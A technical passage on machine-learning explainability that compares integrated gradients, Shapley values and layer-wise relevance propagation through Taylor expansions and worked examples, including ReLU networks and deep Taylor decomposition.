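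In a 1974 book, Aumann and Shapley studied games with infinitely many, individually negligible players. We can treat each feature as a large group of such players, with all the players arriving in random order. When a fraction $t$ of all players has arrived, close to a fraction $t$ of each group has arrived, because a large random sample resembles its population. Nearly every order therefore moves the input approximately along the straight line from $b$ to $x$, so averaging over orders becomes averaging over points on that line.

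Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) illustrate this limit in *OperatorSHAP* with neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input, such as a velocity field sampled on a grid. The grid points are the players. They compared grids of 32 and 128 points for a one-dimensional flow problem. The Shapley values, rescaled for the number of players, were closer to the Aumann–Shapley values on the finer grid.

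A loan application has perhaps 20 features, so the limit does not guarantee that the two methods agree on it. Whether they do depends on the model.

### The equal-exponent condition

On the straight line, every $d_j$ in a Taylor term becomes $t\,d_j$. Differentiating the term with respect to $x_i$ and multiplying by $d_i$ gives $\kappa_i t^{|\kappa|-1}$ times the full term. The average of $t^{|\kappa|-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/|\kappa|$, so feature $i$ gets the share

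$$\frac{\kappa_i}{|\kappa|}.$$

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* proves the same result. The Shapley value gives every member of $S$ the share $1/|S|$. This equals the integrated gradients share for every member only if all the members' exponents are equal.

As with the first-order scores, IG and the single-baseline Shapley value agree at every $x$ near $b$ only if they divide each term of the expansion around $b$ among the features in the same way. For an analytic $f$ and a fixed $b$, this happens exactly when the features in each term all have the same exponent.

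| Model, expanded at an all-zero baseline | Example | IG equals Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Additive: one feature per term | $e^{x_1} + x_2^5$ | yes |
| Multilinear: all exponents are 1 | $x_1x_2x_3$ | yes |
| Quadratic: nothing above second order | $x_1^2 + x_1x_2$ | yes |
| Equal higher exponents | $x_1^2x_2^2$ | yes |
| Unequal exponents | $x_1^2x_2$ | no |

IG and the Shapley value first disagree at third order. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, IG gives $(2/3, 1/3)$ and the Shapley value gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. This term alone causes the gap of 1/3 between the two methods in the running polynomial.

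According to *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022), Sun and Sundararajan noted in 2011 that IG and Shapley values match for multilinear functions and for smooth additive functions. Functions such as $x_1^2x_2^2$ also meet the equal-exponent condition, but only with the right baseline. At $x = (2,3)$ with an all-zero baseline, both methods give $(18, 18)$. With the baseline $(1,1)$, the Shapley values are $(15, 20)$ and IG gives $(14.33, 20.67)$, because expanding around $(1,1)$ produces terms with unequal exponents, such as $d_1^2d_2$.

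If IG and Shapley agree at every baseline, no expansion can contain a term $d_i^2d_j$ with $i \neq j$. Then $\partial^3 f/\partial x_i^2 \partial x_j$ is zero everywhere, so $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$ depends only on $x_i$. Integrating it twice gives a function of $x_i$ alone. Subtracting these functions from $f$ leaves a remainder whose second derivative in each feature is zero, so the remainder is multilinear. IG and Shapley therefore agree at every baseline exactly when $f$ is the sum of an additive function and a multilinear one. Quadratic models have this form because their squares are additive and their products are multilinear.

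### The Shapley value as integrated gradients on another function

We can see the relationship without a Taylor series. Let $z_j$ run from 0 to 1 as feature $j$ moves from its baseline value to its value in $x$. The inputs between $b$ and $x$ fill a cube, with one coalition at each of its $2^n$ corners. The Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs at the corners, so we can replace the model inside the cube with any function that has the same outputs at the corners.

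Owen proposed a particularly convenient replacement in 1972, the multilinear extension:

$$\tilde v(z) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} z_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - z_j).$$

It is the expected value of a coalition that each feature $j$ joins independently with probability $z_j$. Heidari and Rabusseau, whose tensor networks approximate this function, point out that it is the only polynomial that has the right value at every corner and is linear in each $z_j$ separately. In terms of the interaction dividends, it is

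$$\tilde v(z) = \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} I(T) \prod_{j \in T} z_j.$$

The function $\tilde v$ interpolates the corner values of $f$, and we apply IG to it from the corner where all features are absent to the corner where all are present. Every exponent in $\tilde v$ is 1, so each member of $T$ gets $I(T)/|T|$. Adding up a feature's shares over every $T$ that contains it gives its Shapley value for $f$.

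IG uses the model's actual behaviour inside the cube. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the model is $z_1^2z_2$ and the extension is $z_1z_2$. They are equal at all four corners, but at the centre the model gives 1/8 and the extension gives 1/4. Any disagreement between IG and the Shapley value comes from such differences away from the corners.

On the diagonal, where every $z_j$ equals $t$, the $i$th entry of the extension's gradient is the average marginal contribution of feature $i$ when every other feature is present with probability $t$. As Liu and colleagues note, at $t = 0$ this is the effect of inserting the feature alone, and at $t = 1$ it is the leave-one-out effect. At $t = 1/2$ all coalitions of the other features are equally likely, so the entry is the Banzhaf value, another index from game theory.

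The study-room model $3\cdot\text{book} + 2\cdot\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$ is its own multilinear extension. Its gradient on the diagonal is $3 + 2t^2$ for the book and $2t^2$ for both the desk and the lamp.

| Point on the diagonal | Score | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | Single-feature insertion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $t = 1/2$ | Banzhaf value | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
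| $t = 1$ | Leave-one-out | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Average over $t$ | Shapley value | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

Only averaging the gradient gives attributions with the right sum. The Banzhaf value gives each coalition of the other features equal weight, while the Shapley value gives each coalition size equal total weight. Suppose each feature arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature is already present with probability $t$. Since all arrival orders are equally likely, averaging feature $i$'s expected contribution over $t$ gives its Shapley value.

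### Extending the expansion to interactions

The multilinear extension also leads to a way of scoring groups of features. Expand $\tilde v$ along the diagonal around $t = 0$, but stop at some order $k$ and let the highest-order terms absorb the remainder. The result is the Shapley–Taylor interaction index. Groups smaller than $k$ keep their own dividends, and a group $S$ of exactly $k$ features gets

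$$\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}}.$$

The formula divides each interaction among more than $k$ features equally among the groups of $k$ features within it, so the total is still $v(N)$. With $k = 1$, it reduces to the Shapley value.

With $k = 2$, the book alone gets a score of 3 in the study-room model, and each of the three pairs gets 2/3. A reader might conclude that the desk and the lamp interact as a pair, although neither has any effect without the book. Raising $k$ to 3 gives the three-way interaction its own score, but the number of groups grows quickly with $k$.

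Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, compare this index with Integrated Hessians, which finds interactions by applying IG twice. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the first application gives each feature $x_1x_2/2$, and applying IG to those attributions gives 1/4 to each feature alone and 1/2 to the pair. The Shapley–Taylor index of order 2 assigns the full value of 1 to the pair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reasonably call the term "lone interaction" for the single-feature part a misnomer, since neither feature has any effect alone here.

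### Edge paths and the straight line

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) describes both the Shapley value and IG as gradients integrated along paths. Adding features one at a time traces a path along the edges of the cube. Only one feature changes on each edge, so it gets the whole change in $f$, which is its marginal contribution. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all $n!$ such paths, one for each order. IG uses a single path, the diagonal.

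With two features, a little geometry gives the exact difference. Consider the rectangle with corners $b$ and $x$, and let feature 1's credit be $A$ if it moves first. The straight line divides the rectangle into two triangles. Let $L$ be the integral of $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ over the triangle between the line and the path on which feature 1 moves first, and let $U$ be the integral over the other triangle. Feature 1's credit is then:

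- $A$ on the path where it moves first
- $A + L$ on the straight line
- $A + L + U$ on the path where it moves second.

The Shapley value averages the two edge paths, so

$$\text{IG}_1 - \phi_1 = \frac{L - U}{2}.$$

For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the mixed derivative is $2x_1$, which gives $L = 2/3$ and $U = 1/3$. IG and the Shapley value therefore differ by $(L-U)/2 = 1/6$ for each feature. They match when $L = U$, meaning the mixed derivative has the same integral on both sides of the line. This is always true when the mixed derivative is constant, and Ward and colleagues prove that the methods agree on any sum of single-feature functions and two-feature products.

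The straight-line path can split credit very unevenly. Suppose a decision tree returns 1 if $x_1 > 0.5$ and $x_2 > 0.2$, and 0 otherwise, with $x = (1,1)$ and an all-zero baseline. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, so ordinary IG gives both features zero credit even though the output changes. Ward and colleagues use Generalized Integrated Gradients, a variant that also counts the jumps. The path crosses the threshold for $x_2$ at $t = 0.2$, where the output stays at 0, and the threshold for $x_1$ at $t = 0.5$, where it jumps to 1. Feature 1 therefore gets all the credit, whereas the Shapley values are $(1/2, 1/2)$.

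Ward and colleagues nevertheless prefer the straight line, because edge paths go further from the training data, where the model has little support. They compared the methods on models with different amounts of missing data and found the Shapley attributions less consistent. Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar point about images. With a black baseline, IG evaluates the model on dimmed copies of a photograph, while the Shapley value uses copies with some pixels blacked out.

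IG can depend on how the model behaves off the data even when its path stays on the data. In the earlier sensor example, $f = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$, the two features are always equal in the data, so the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ never leaves the data. IG still gives $(11, -10)$, the same as the Shapley value, because a partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature alone, and even a tiny change of that kind moves off the line.

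### Which split is fairer?

For a given $v$, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies the four axioms. When a feature can take values between $b_i$ and $x_i$, IG satisfies them too, so they no longer determine a single method. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish the two methods using results that Friedman and Moulin proved for cost sharing in 1999. The characterisations of both methods add affine scale invariance, so changing a feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the scores. They differ in one further axiom.

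| Property | Shapley value | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Linear change of units leaves scores unchanged | yes | yes |
| Nonlinear re-expression leaves scores unchanged | yes | no |
| Scores are proportional to $x_i$ when $b = 0$ and only $\sum_i x_i$ matters | no | yes |
| If $f$ never falls as $x_i$ rises, neither does feature $i$'s score | yes | no |

Sundararajan and Najmi show that adding the third property, proportionality, leaves only IG, and adding the fourth, demand monotonicity, leaves only the Shapley value.

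The function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1,2)$, with an all-zero baseline, illustrates proportionality. If the features are two sums of money paid into the same account, each unit should presumably count the same. IG gives $(9, 18)$, which is proportional to the inputs. Feature 1 adds 1 if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 10, and feature 2 gets the remaining 17. A third method, serial cost sharing, increases both features at the same rate until each reaches its final value. It gives $(4, 23)$ because the last unit, which adds the most, belongs to feature 2 alone.

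The same property is useful for logistic regression. If $f = g(\sum_i w_ix_i)$ for some smooth curve $g$, every partial derivative contains the same factor $g'$, so the IG scores are proportional to $w_id_i$ whatever $g$ is. In the earlier example with logit $x_1 + x_2$ and input $(3,1)$, IG on the probability scale gives $(0.362, 0.121)$, which keeps the logit's 3 to 1 ratio. The Shapley values are $(0.352, 0.130)$, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1.

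The first argument for the Shapley value is that it stays the same when a feature is re-expressed. Suppose $x_1^2x_2$ is the volume of a box with a square base, where $x_1$ is the side of the base and $x_2$ is the height. At $(1,1)$, IG attributes 2/3 of the volume to $x_1$. If the database instead stores the area of the base, $u = x_1^2$, the model becomes $ux_2$ and IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, although the box is the same. The Shapley value is $(1/2, 1/2)$ either way, because it uses only two values of each feature and relabeling them doesn't affect the result. Ward and colleagues also consider this invariance desirable, although they prefer the straight line.

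IG can also lower a feature's score when the feature increases and the output does not fall. Let $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_2 = 1$ and an all-zero baseline. Raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers feature 1's IG score from 0.9 to 0, because IG gives all the credit to whichever input is smaller along the line from the baseline, and that is no longer $x_1$. Feature 1's Shapley value is half the minimum, so it rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

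Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function at $(5,1)$. IG gives $(0, 1)$, crediting only the feature that limits the output. They report Shapley values of $(2.5, -1.5)$, but these are correct only if the minimum is taken over the features that are present. If absent features are set to zero, as their definition requires, the output is zero unless both features are present, so the Shapley values are $(1/2, 1/2)$.

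Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider IG's split more equitable than Shapley's for a term such as $x_1^{100}x_2$, where IG gives feature 1 a share of 100/101 and Shapley gives it 1/2. They also prove that, under some continuity conditions, a gradient-based method on analytic functions is fully determined by how it divides single products of powers among the features. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on the purpose of the explanation.

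The box suggests when to prefer each method. An exponent describes how the output depends on a feature recorded in a particular way. It is meaningful if the features share a natural unit, such as money or pixel brightness. In most tabular data, analysts choose how to record a feature, such as using income or its logarithm, for convenience, and a score that depends on that choice is hard to defend.

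The axiomatic case for IG is also weaker than its popularity suggests. The 2017 paper claimed that its axioms single out IG, but others later found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give replacement sets of axioms. One set combines linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and proportionality with a rule that scores can't be negative if $f$ never decreases along the path from the baseline to the input. Because this result assumes proportionality, it can't persuade someone who rejects that axiom.

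### From one method to the other in small steps

Sundararajan and Najmi connect the Shapley value to IG by dividing each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treating every step as a player. They compute the Shapley values of this larger game and add up the values of each feature's steps. With $m = 1$, this gives the ordinary Shapley value. As $m$ grows, the paths produced by random orders of the steps stay closer to the diagonal, and for a smooth function the scores approach IG.

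For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, feature 1's share works out as

$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{6m},$$

which is 1/2 for one step, 7/12 for two and 0.65 for ten.

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) turns this into a practical method for counterfactuals, such as the changes that would get a rejected applicant a loan. It applies the steps to each interaction separately. Only the number of steps each feature takes matters, so an interaction among $k$ features with $m$ steps each needs about $(m+1)^k$ model values instead of $2^{km}$. In the paper's experiments, between 4 and 15 steps were enough.

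They test the method on a function with the term $x_1x_2^2$, call the split of 1/3 to 2/3 the ground truth, and say the equal split has an "irreducible bias" relative to it. But the 1/3 to 2/3 split is the IG score, and the method's scores converge to it by theorem. If one records $x_2^2$ instead of $x_2$, that ground truth becomes 1/2 to 1/2. The test confirms that the algorithm works but doesn't show which split is right.

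The real data show how often the choice matters:

- **German credit data.** Among 138 rejected applicants with successful counterfactuals, 17 (12.3%) got a different ranking of the changed features. The counterfactuals changed 2.5 features on average, so there were few rankings to disagree about.
- **Heart disease.** For one pair of patients, a three-way interaction was worth 0.0103. The equal split gave cholesterol +0.0034, and the stepped method gave it −0.0044.
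- **Handwritten digits.** Belahcen and Mussard turned a 1 into a 7 by changing 109 pixels in order of their scores. The area under the curve of the model's confidence was 0.8928 for the stepped method and 0.8916 for the equal split. Ordering pixels by how much they changed gave 0.5823.

Belahcen and Mussard call the positive cholesterol score an error that could misdirect treatment. That conclusion depends on the stepped split being correct, and it rests on one small interaction in one pair of patients. They also call the 12.3% a measure of faithfulness, though it is only a rate of disagreement. The digit result is close to a tie and comes from a single pair of images.

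They also justify unequal shares by arguing that a feature which enables an interaction early deserves more credit, which is doubtful too. In the decision tree with thresholds at 0.5 and 0.2, feature 2 passes its threshold early and enables the interaction, but with many small steps nearly all the credit goes to feature 1, which passes its threshold last.

In one of Belahcen and Mussard's credit examples, an interaction worth 0.132 between checking-account status and credit history is split unequally, with 0.114 going to the account and 0.018 to the history. They say that for categorical features they interpolate linearly between the model's outputs for the two categories. If they had done so for both features, the interaction would be a plain product and would split equally. So they must have treated the category codes of at least one feature as numbers, and used the model's outputs at values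 between two codes, which no applicant can have.

### Many baselines

Expected gradients averages IG over baselines drawn from background data:

$$\text{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{b,\,t}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t(x - b)\bigr)\right].$$

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from background data. One can estimate it by drawing a random background example and a random $t$ for each gradient, without computing a separate integral for each baseline. The corresponding Shapley value is the interventional one, averaged over the same examples. The two agree for any background data if the model is the sum of an additive and a multilinear function. For other models, they agree only if their differences at the individual baselines cancel in the average.

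Ward and colleagues suggest that averaging over many references often brings the methods close together, especially if the model is nearly linear and the references are spread evenly and independently. The function $x_1^2x_2$ shows what averaging does. With the baseline $b$, IG exceeds feature 1's Shapley value by

$$\frac{(x_1 - b_1)^2(x_2 - b_2)}{6}.$$

At $x = (1,1)$ this is 1/6 for an all-zero baseline. Averaged over baselines spread evenly across the unit square, it falls to 1/36. The single baseline $(1/2, 1/2)$ gives a slightly smaller value, 1/48, so the improvement comes from using baselines closer to the input. Averaging itself helps when some baselines lie above the input and others below it, because $x_2 - b_2$ then changes sign.

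The usual reason for using expected gradients is different: it makes the attribution depend less on any one baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) describes averaging this way and cites Sturmfels and colleagues, who argue that each baseline encodes its own notion of a missing feature. It also mentions Shapley Integrated Gradients, which chooses its baselines to imitate Shapley coalitions more closely. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) points out that such averaging methods still evaluate the model one input at a time along each path. They can therefore evaluate it on unrealistic blends of the input and a baseline as often as plain IG does.

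### Combining coalitions and paths

*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) combines the two approaches in one score. It draws coalitions with Shapley weights. For each coalition, it moves the members and the new feature $i$ together from baseline to input and averages the derivative with respect to $i$ along the path. It can also give more weight to inputs close to $x$.

The combination discounts interactions twice. In a multilinear model with plain Shapley weights, a feature $i$ that interacts with $d-1$ others gets credit for the interaction only if all of them are in the coalition. This has probability $1/d$, and averaging along the joint path brings in another factor of $1/d$. Each of the $d$ features therefore gets $1/d^2$ of the interaction, and together they get $1/d$. For the study-room model, the scores are 3.22 for the book and 0.22 each for the desk and the lamp, which total 3.67 of the 5 to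 be explained. If the coalition members were already at their final values and only feature $i$ moved, the integral would equal the marginal contribution and the result would be the Shapley value.

Fanale derives this shortfall himself and presents its exact formula as an advantage, since a user can separate the shortfall from sampling error. He also proves that any linear and continuous attribution method can be written as a weighted integral of the same general form. This result concerns notation more than quality, since IG and the Shapley value both fit the form and still disagree. The experiments so far are preliminary and use 1,187 images of breast tissue. The plain GRALIS score omits half of every pairwise interaction and two thirds of every three-way one, so it cannot replace IG or the Shapley value for a model with interactions.

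## ReLU networks and layer-wise relevance propagation

The conditions for IG and gradient × input to match the Shapley value rest on a Taylor series that holds all the way from the baseline to the input. ReLU networks, which include many image classifiers, usually have no such series. Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and replaces a negative result with zero:

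$$a_k = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + \theta_k\Bigr).$$

Here $a_j$ is the output, or activation, of neuron $j$ in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$, and $\theta_k$ is a constant called the bias.

As long as no neuron switches on or off, $f$ is affine and all derivatives beyond the first are zero. Where a neuron switches, the gradient of $f$ jumps. To see the problem with a single neuron, let $f = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, with $x = (2,1)$ and an all-zero baseline.

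| Coalition | Mixed input | Output | Interaction dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (2, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The two features have an interaction dividend of −1, which comes entirely from the kink. The Taylor series around $x$ is $x_1 - x_2$, which has no term with both features, so a term-by-term comparison would wrongly suggest that all the methods agree. Expanding at the baseline doesn't help, because $(0,0)$ lies on the kink and $f$ has no gradient there.

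### Four methods that coincide without biases

Suppose that all the biases are zero. Multiplying a neuron's inputs by a positive number $t$ multiplies its weighted sum by $t$, and therefore its output too. The next layer receives inputs multiplied by $t$, and so on up to the output, so

$$f(tx) = t\,f(x) \quad \text{for } t > 0.$$

This property is called positive homogeneity. Max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several activations, preserve it. Biases break it, and so do attention layers, which multiply activations together.

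Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ and dividing by $t$ shows that $\partial f/\partial x_i$ has the same value at $tx$ as at $x$. The gradient is therefore constant along the ray from zero through $x$, if $x$ is not on a kink. IG from an all-zero baseline averages the gradient along this ray from zero to $x$ and multiplies it by the input, so it equals gradient × input. Differentiating with respect to $t$ instead, and setting $t = 1$, gives $\sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i = f(x)$, so gradient × input also satisfies completeness.

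A Taylor expansion near zero, at $\varepsilon x$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$, gives feature $i$ the score $(1-\varepsilon)\,x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ and leaves the constant $\varepsilon f(x)$ unexplained. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the scores approach gradient × input and the constant vanishes. Samek and colleagues state in their Proposition 2 that IG matches this expansion.

Their Proposition 3 adds the simplest rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-0. The output neuron starts with a relevance of $f(x)$. Each neuron $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum:

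$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k.$$

To see what this computes, write each neuron's relevance as $R_k = a_k c_k$. For a neuron that is on, the denominator equals $a_k$ and cancels, which leaves

$$R_j = a_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_{k \text{ on}} w_{jk}\, c_k.$$

That is the chain rule for the gradient of a ReLU network. Since $c = 1$ at the output, $c_i$ is $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input layer, so LRP-0 gives $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed DeepLIFT, noted this in 2016.

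For a bias-free network, 50 steps of IG from zero therefore give the same scores as one gradient, with 50 times the computation. The scores also have all of that gradient's noise. For this reason, Samek and colleagues instead averaged IG over five random starting points near zero in their experiments, with five steps each.

### Why the Shapley value differs

At $(2,1)$ the gradient of $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ is $(1,-1)$, so all four methods give $(2,-1)$. Adding feature 1 raises the output by 2 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Adding feature 2 leaves the output unchanged if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

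The difference comes from the input $(0,1)$, where feature 1 is missing. The neuron is already off there, so feature 2 cannot reduce its output. IG's path never reaches that linear piece because it stays on the ray through $x$.

Moving the input towards zero doesn't reduce the relative difference between the methods, although it often does for smooth functions. At $(0.2, 0.1)$ the gradient × input scores are $(0.2, -0.1)$ and the Shapley values are $(0.15, -0.05)$. These are all a tenth of their earlier size, but the gradient × input score for feature 2 is still twice its Shapley value.

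Shapley values and gradient × input scores agree if the affine function that the network follows near $x$ also gives the network's output at all $2^n$ mixed inputs. If this function has slopes $w_1, \dots, w_n$, every marginal contribution of feature $i$ is $w_i d_i$, so its Shapley value and its gradient × input score are both $w_i d_i$. The function has to match $f$ around $x$ as well as at the mixed inputs, because kinks elsewhere can change the gradient at $x$ without changing any coalition's value.

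The condition always holds if no neuron switches on or off anywhere between the mixed inputs, and then IG agrees too. For example, with the baseline $(1.9, 0.9)$ instead of zero, $x_1 - x_2$ is positive at all four mixed inputs, so all the methods give $(0.1, -0.1)$.

With an all-zero baseline, the condition is much harder to meet. If a bias-free neuron is on and a feature contributes negatively to its weighted sum, the neuron is off when only that feature is present. A single neuron that is on therefore meets the condition only if none of its features contributes negatively. In a larger network, the differences can cancel. For example, $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) - \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ equals $x_1 - x_2$. But trained networks have many weights of both signs, and there is no reason to expect exact cancellation in general.

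Neurons that are off at $x$ can also make the Shapley values differ from the other scores. At $(1,2)$, the output and gradient of $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ are both zero, so all four methods give $(0,0)$. The Shapley values are $(0.5, -0.5)$, because feature 1 would turn the neuron on if feature 2 were missing.

Samek and colleagues' overview of which methods fit which framework lists no method that matches the Shapley value for deep ReLU networks. Leave-one-out occlusion, which matched the Shapley value for additive models, gives scores of $(1,-1)$ at the input $(2,1)$, and these don't sum to the output.

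### What a bias changes

Let $f = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, again with an all-zero baseline. At $(1,1)$ the output is 1 and the gradient is $(1,1)$, so gradient × input gives $(1,1)$, which sums to twice the output. On the line from zero to $(1,1)$, the neuron is off for the first half and on for the second, so the average gradient and the IG scores are both $(1/2, 1/2)$. The Shapley values are also $(1/2, 1/2)$, because the output is zero unless both features are present.

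IG and the Shapley value agree here only because the two features are interchangeable. At $(2,1)$ all three methods differ:

| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Scores at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| IG | (1/2, 1/2) | (4/3, 2/3) |
| Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/2, 1/2) |
| Total to explain | 1 | 2 |

LRP-0 still gives the same scores as gradient × input if the denominator includes the bias. At $(1,1)$, the two features get 1 each and the bias gets −1, so the scores sum to the output only if the bias is counted. An analyst whose LRP-0 scores don't sum to the output should check the biases before suspecting a programming error.

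### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their LRP rules largely by trial. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derive similar rules from Taylor expansions. A single expansion of the whole network needs a root point that is hard to find. They use a separate expansion for every neuron, whose root points take only a line of algebra. The procedure, deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), runs as follows:

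1. Set the relevance of the output neuron to $f(x)$.
2. Treat the relevance $R_k$ of each neuron as a function of the activations in the layer below. The true function is complicated, since it depends on the whole network above, so replace it with a relevance model, $\hat R_k(a) = c_k \max(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + \theta_k)$. The factor $c_k = R_k/a_k$ is treated as a constant.
3. Choose a root point $\tilde a^{(k)}$ on the neuron's kink, where its weighted sum plus bias is exactly zero.
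4. Send each neuron $j$ below the first-order term as a message, $R_{j \leftarrow k} = c_k w_{jk}\,(a_j - \tilde a_j^{(k)})$.
5. Add up the messages that each neuron receives, and repeat the process one layer down until it reaches the input.

The relevance model is linear between the root point and the actual activations, so the messages from neuron $k$ sum to $c_k(a_k - 0) = R_k$. Every layer therefore has the same total relevance, and the final scores sum to $f(x)$.

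Montavon and colleagues tested conservation on a network with 400 hidden neurons that detected a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. A single Taylor expansion of the whole network, at a nearby point where the output was below a tenth of its original value, lost a large part of the relevance, whereas DTD conserved all of it, as their theorem guarantees.

Like completeness, conservation allows many different sets of scores. In DTD, the root points determine how each neuron divides its relevance.

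### From root points to propagation rules

Montavon and colleagues choose the root point according to which input values are possible. If a neuron's inputs can be any real numbers, they take the nearest root. This gives the $w^2$-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. For inputs that can't be negative, such as ReLU activations, Montavon and colleagues lower only those with positive weights until the neuron's output reaches zero. This gives the $z^+$-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. A third rule, $z^{\mathcal B}$, keeps the root point within the range of valid pixel values.

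LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator of LRP-0. For a positive ε and an active neuron, this is the same as expanding at $\delta a$, where $\delta = \varepsilon/(a_k + \varepsilon)$. Samek, Arras and colleagues write in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the constant absorbs relevance when the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradictory.

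LRP-γ, from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, favours positive contributions without ignoring negative ones. Samek and colleagues derive it from DTD in their Proposition 4. Start at the activations $a$ and lower each of them in proportion to its size, but lower those with positive weights $1 + \gamma$ times as fast:

$$\tilde a_j = a_j - t\,a_j\,(1 + \gamma\,\mathbf 1_{w_{jk} \ge 0}).$$

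The indicator $\mathbf 1_{w_{jk} \ge 0}$ is 1 if the weight is not negative and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the message formula gives

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = t\,c_k\,a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+),$$

where $w_{jk}^+ = \max(0, w_{jk})$. The messages must sum to $R_k$, which fixes $t$ and gives the rule

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\, R_k.$$

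With $\gamma = 0$ this rule is LRP-0, and as $\gamma \to \infty$ it approaches the $z^+$-rule. The next table shows the results of applying the rules to $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ at $(2,1)$, where the output is 1.

| Rule | Expansion point | Distance from $x$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | (2, −1) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.79 | (1.6, −0.8) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | (1.5, −0.5) |
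| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.37 | (1.33, −0.33) |
| $z^+$-rule | (1, 1) | 1.00 | (1, 0) |
| $w^2$-rule | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) |

Each method's scores sum to 1, except those from LRP-ε, which absorbs 0.2. The $w^2$-rule gives feature 2 a positive score although its weight is negative. This is because feature 2 is lower than it is at the nearest root, $(1.5, 1.5)$, and the lower value raises the output.

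### No fixed γ reproduces the Shapley value

LRP-γ with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives exactly the Shapley values at $(2,1)$. At $(3,1)$ the Shapley values are $(2.5, -0.5)$, but LRP-γ with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives $(2.57, -0.57)$. Matching them takes $\gamma = 2/3$. In general, for $x_1 > x_2 > 0$, the match requires

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{x_2}{x_1},$$

so the right setting depends on the input. It is about 0.09 at $(1.1, 1)$ and 0.9 at $(10, 1)$.

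With more features, there may be no suitable γ even for a single input. For $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ at $(2,1,2)$, the Shapley values are $(1.33, 0.83, -1.17)$, and the first two are in a ratio of 1.6 to 1. LRP-γ divides relevance among a neuron's positive contributions in proportion to their size, so it gives a ratio of 2 to 1 for every γ.

No rule that conserves relevance neuron by neuron can recover the Shapley values $(0.5, -0.5)$ for a neuron that is off either, because such a neuron has no relevance to pass on under the relevance model.

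LRP-γ scores do share one useful property with Shapley values: they don't jump at the kink. The table shows the scores for $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ as $x_1$ crosses 1 with $x_2$ fixed at 1.

| Input | Gradient × input | LRP-γ, γ = 1 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.495, −0.495) |
| (1.01, 1) | (1.01, −1) | (0.02, −0.01) | (0.51, −0.50) |

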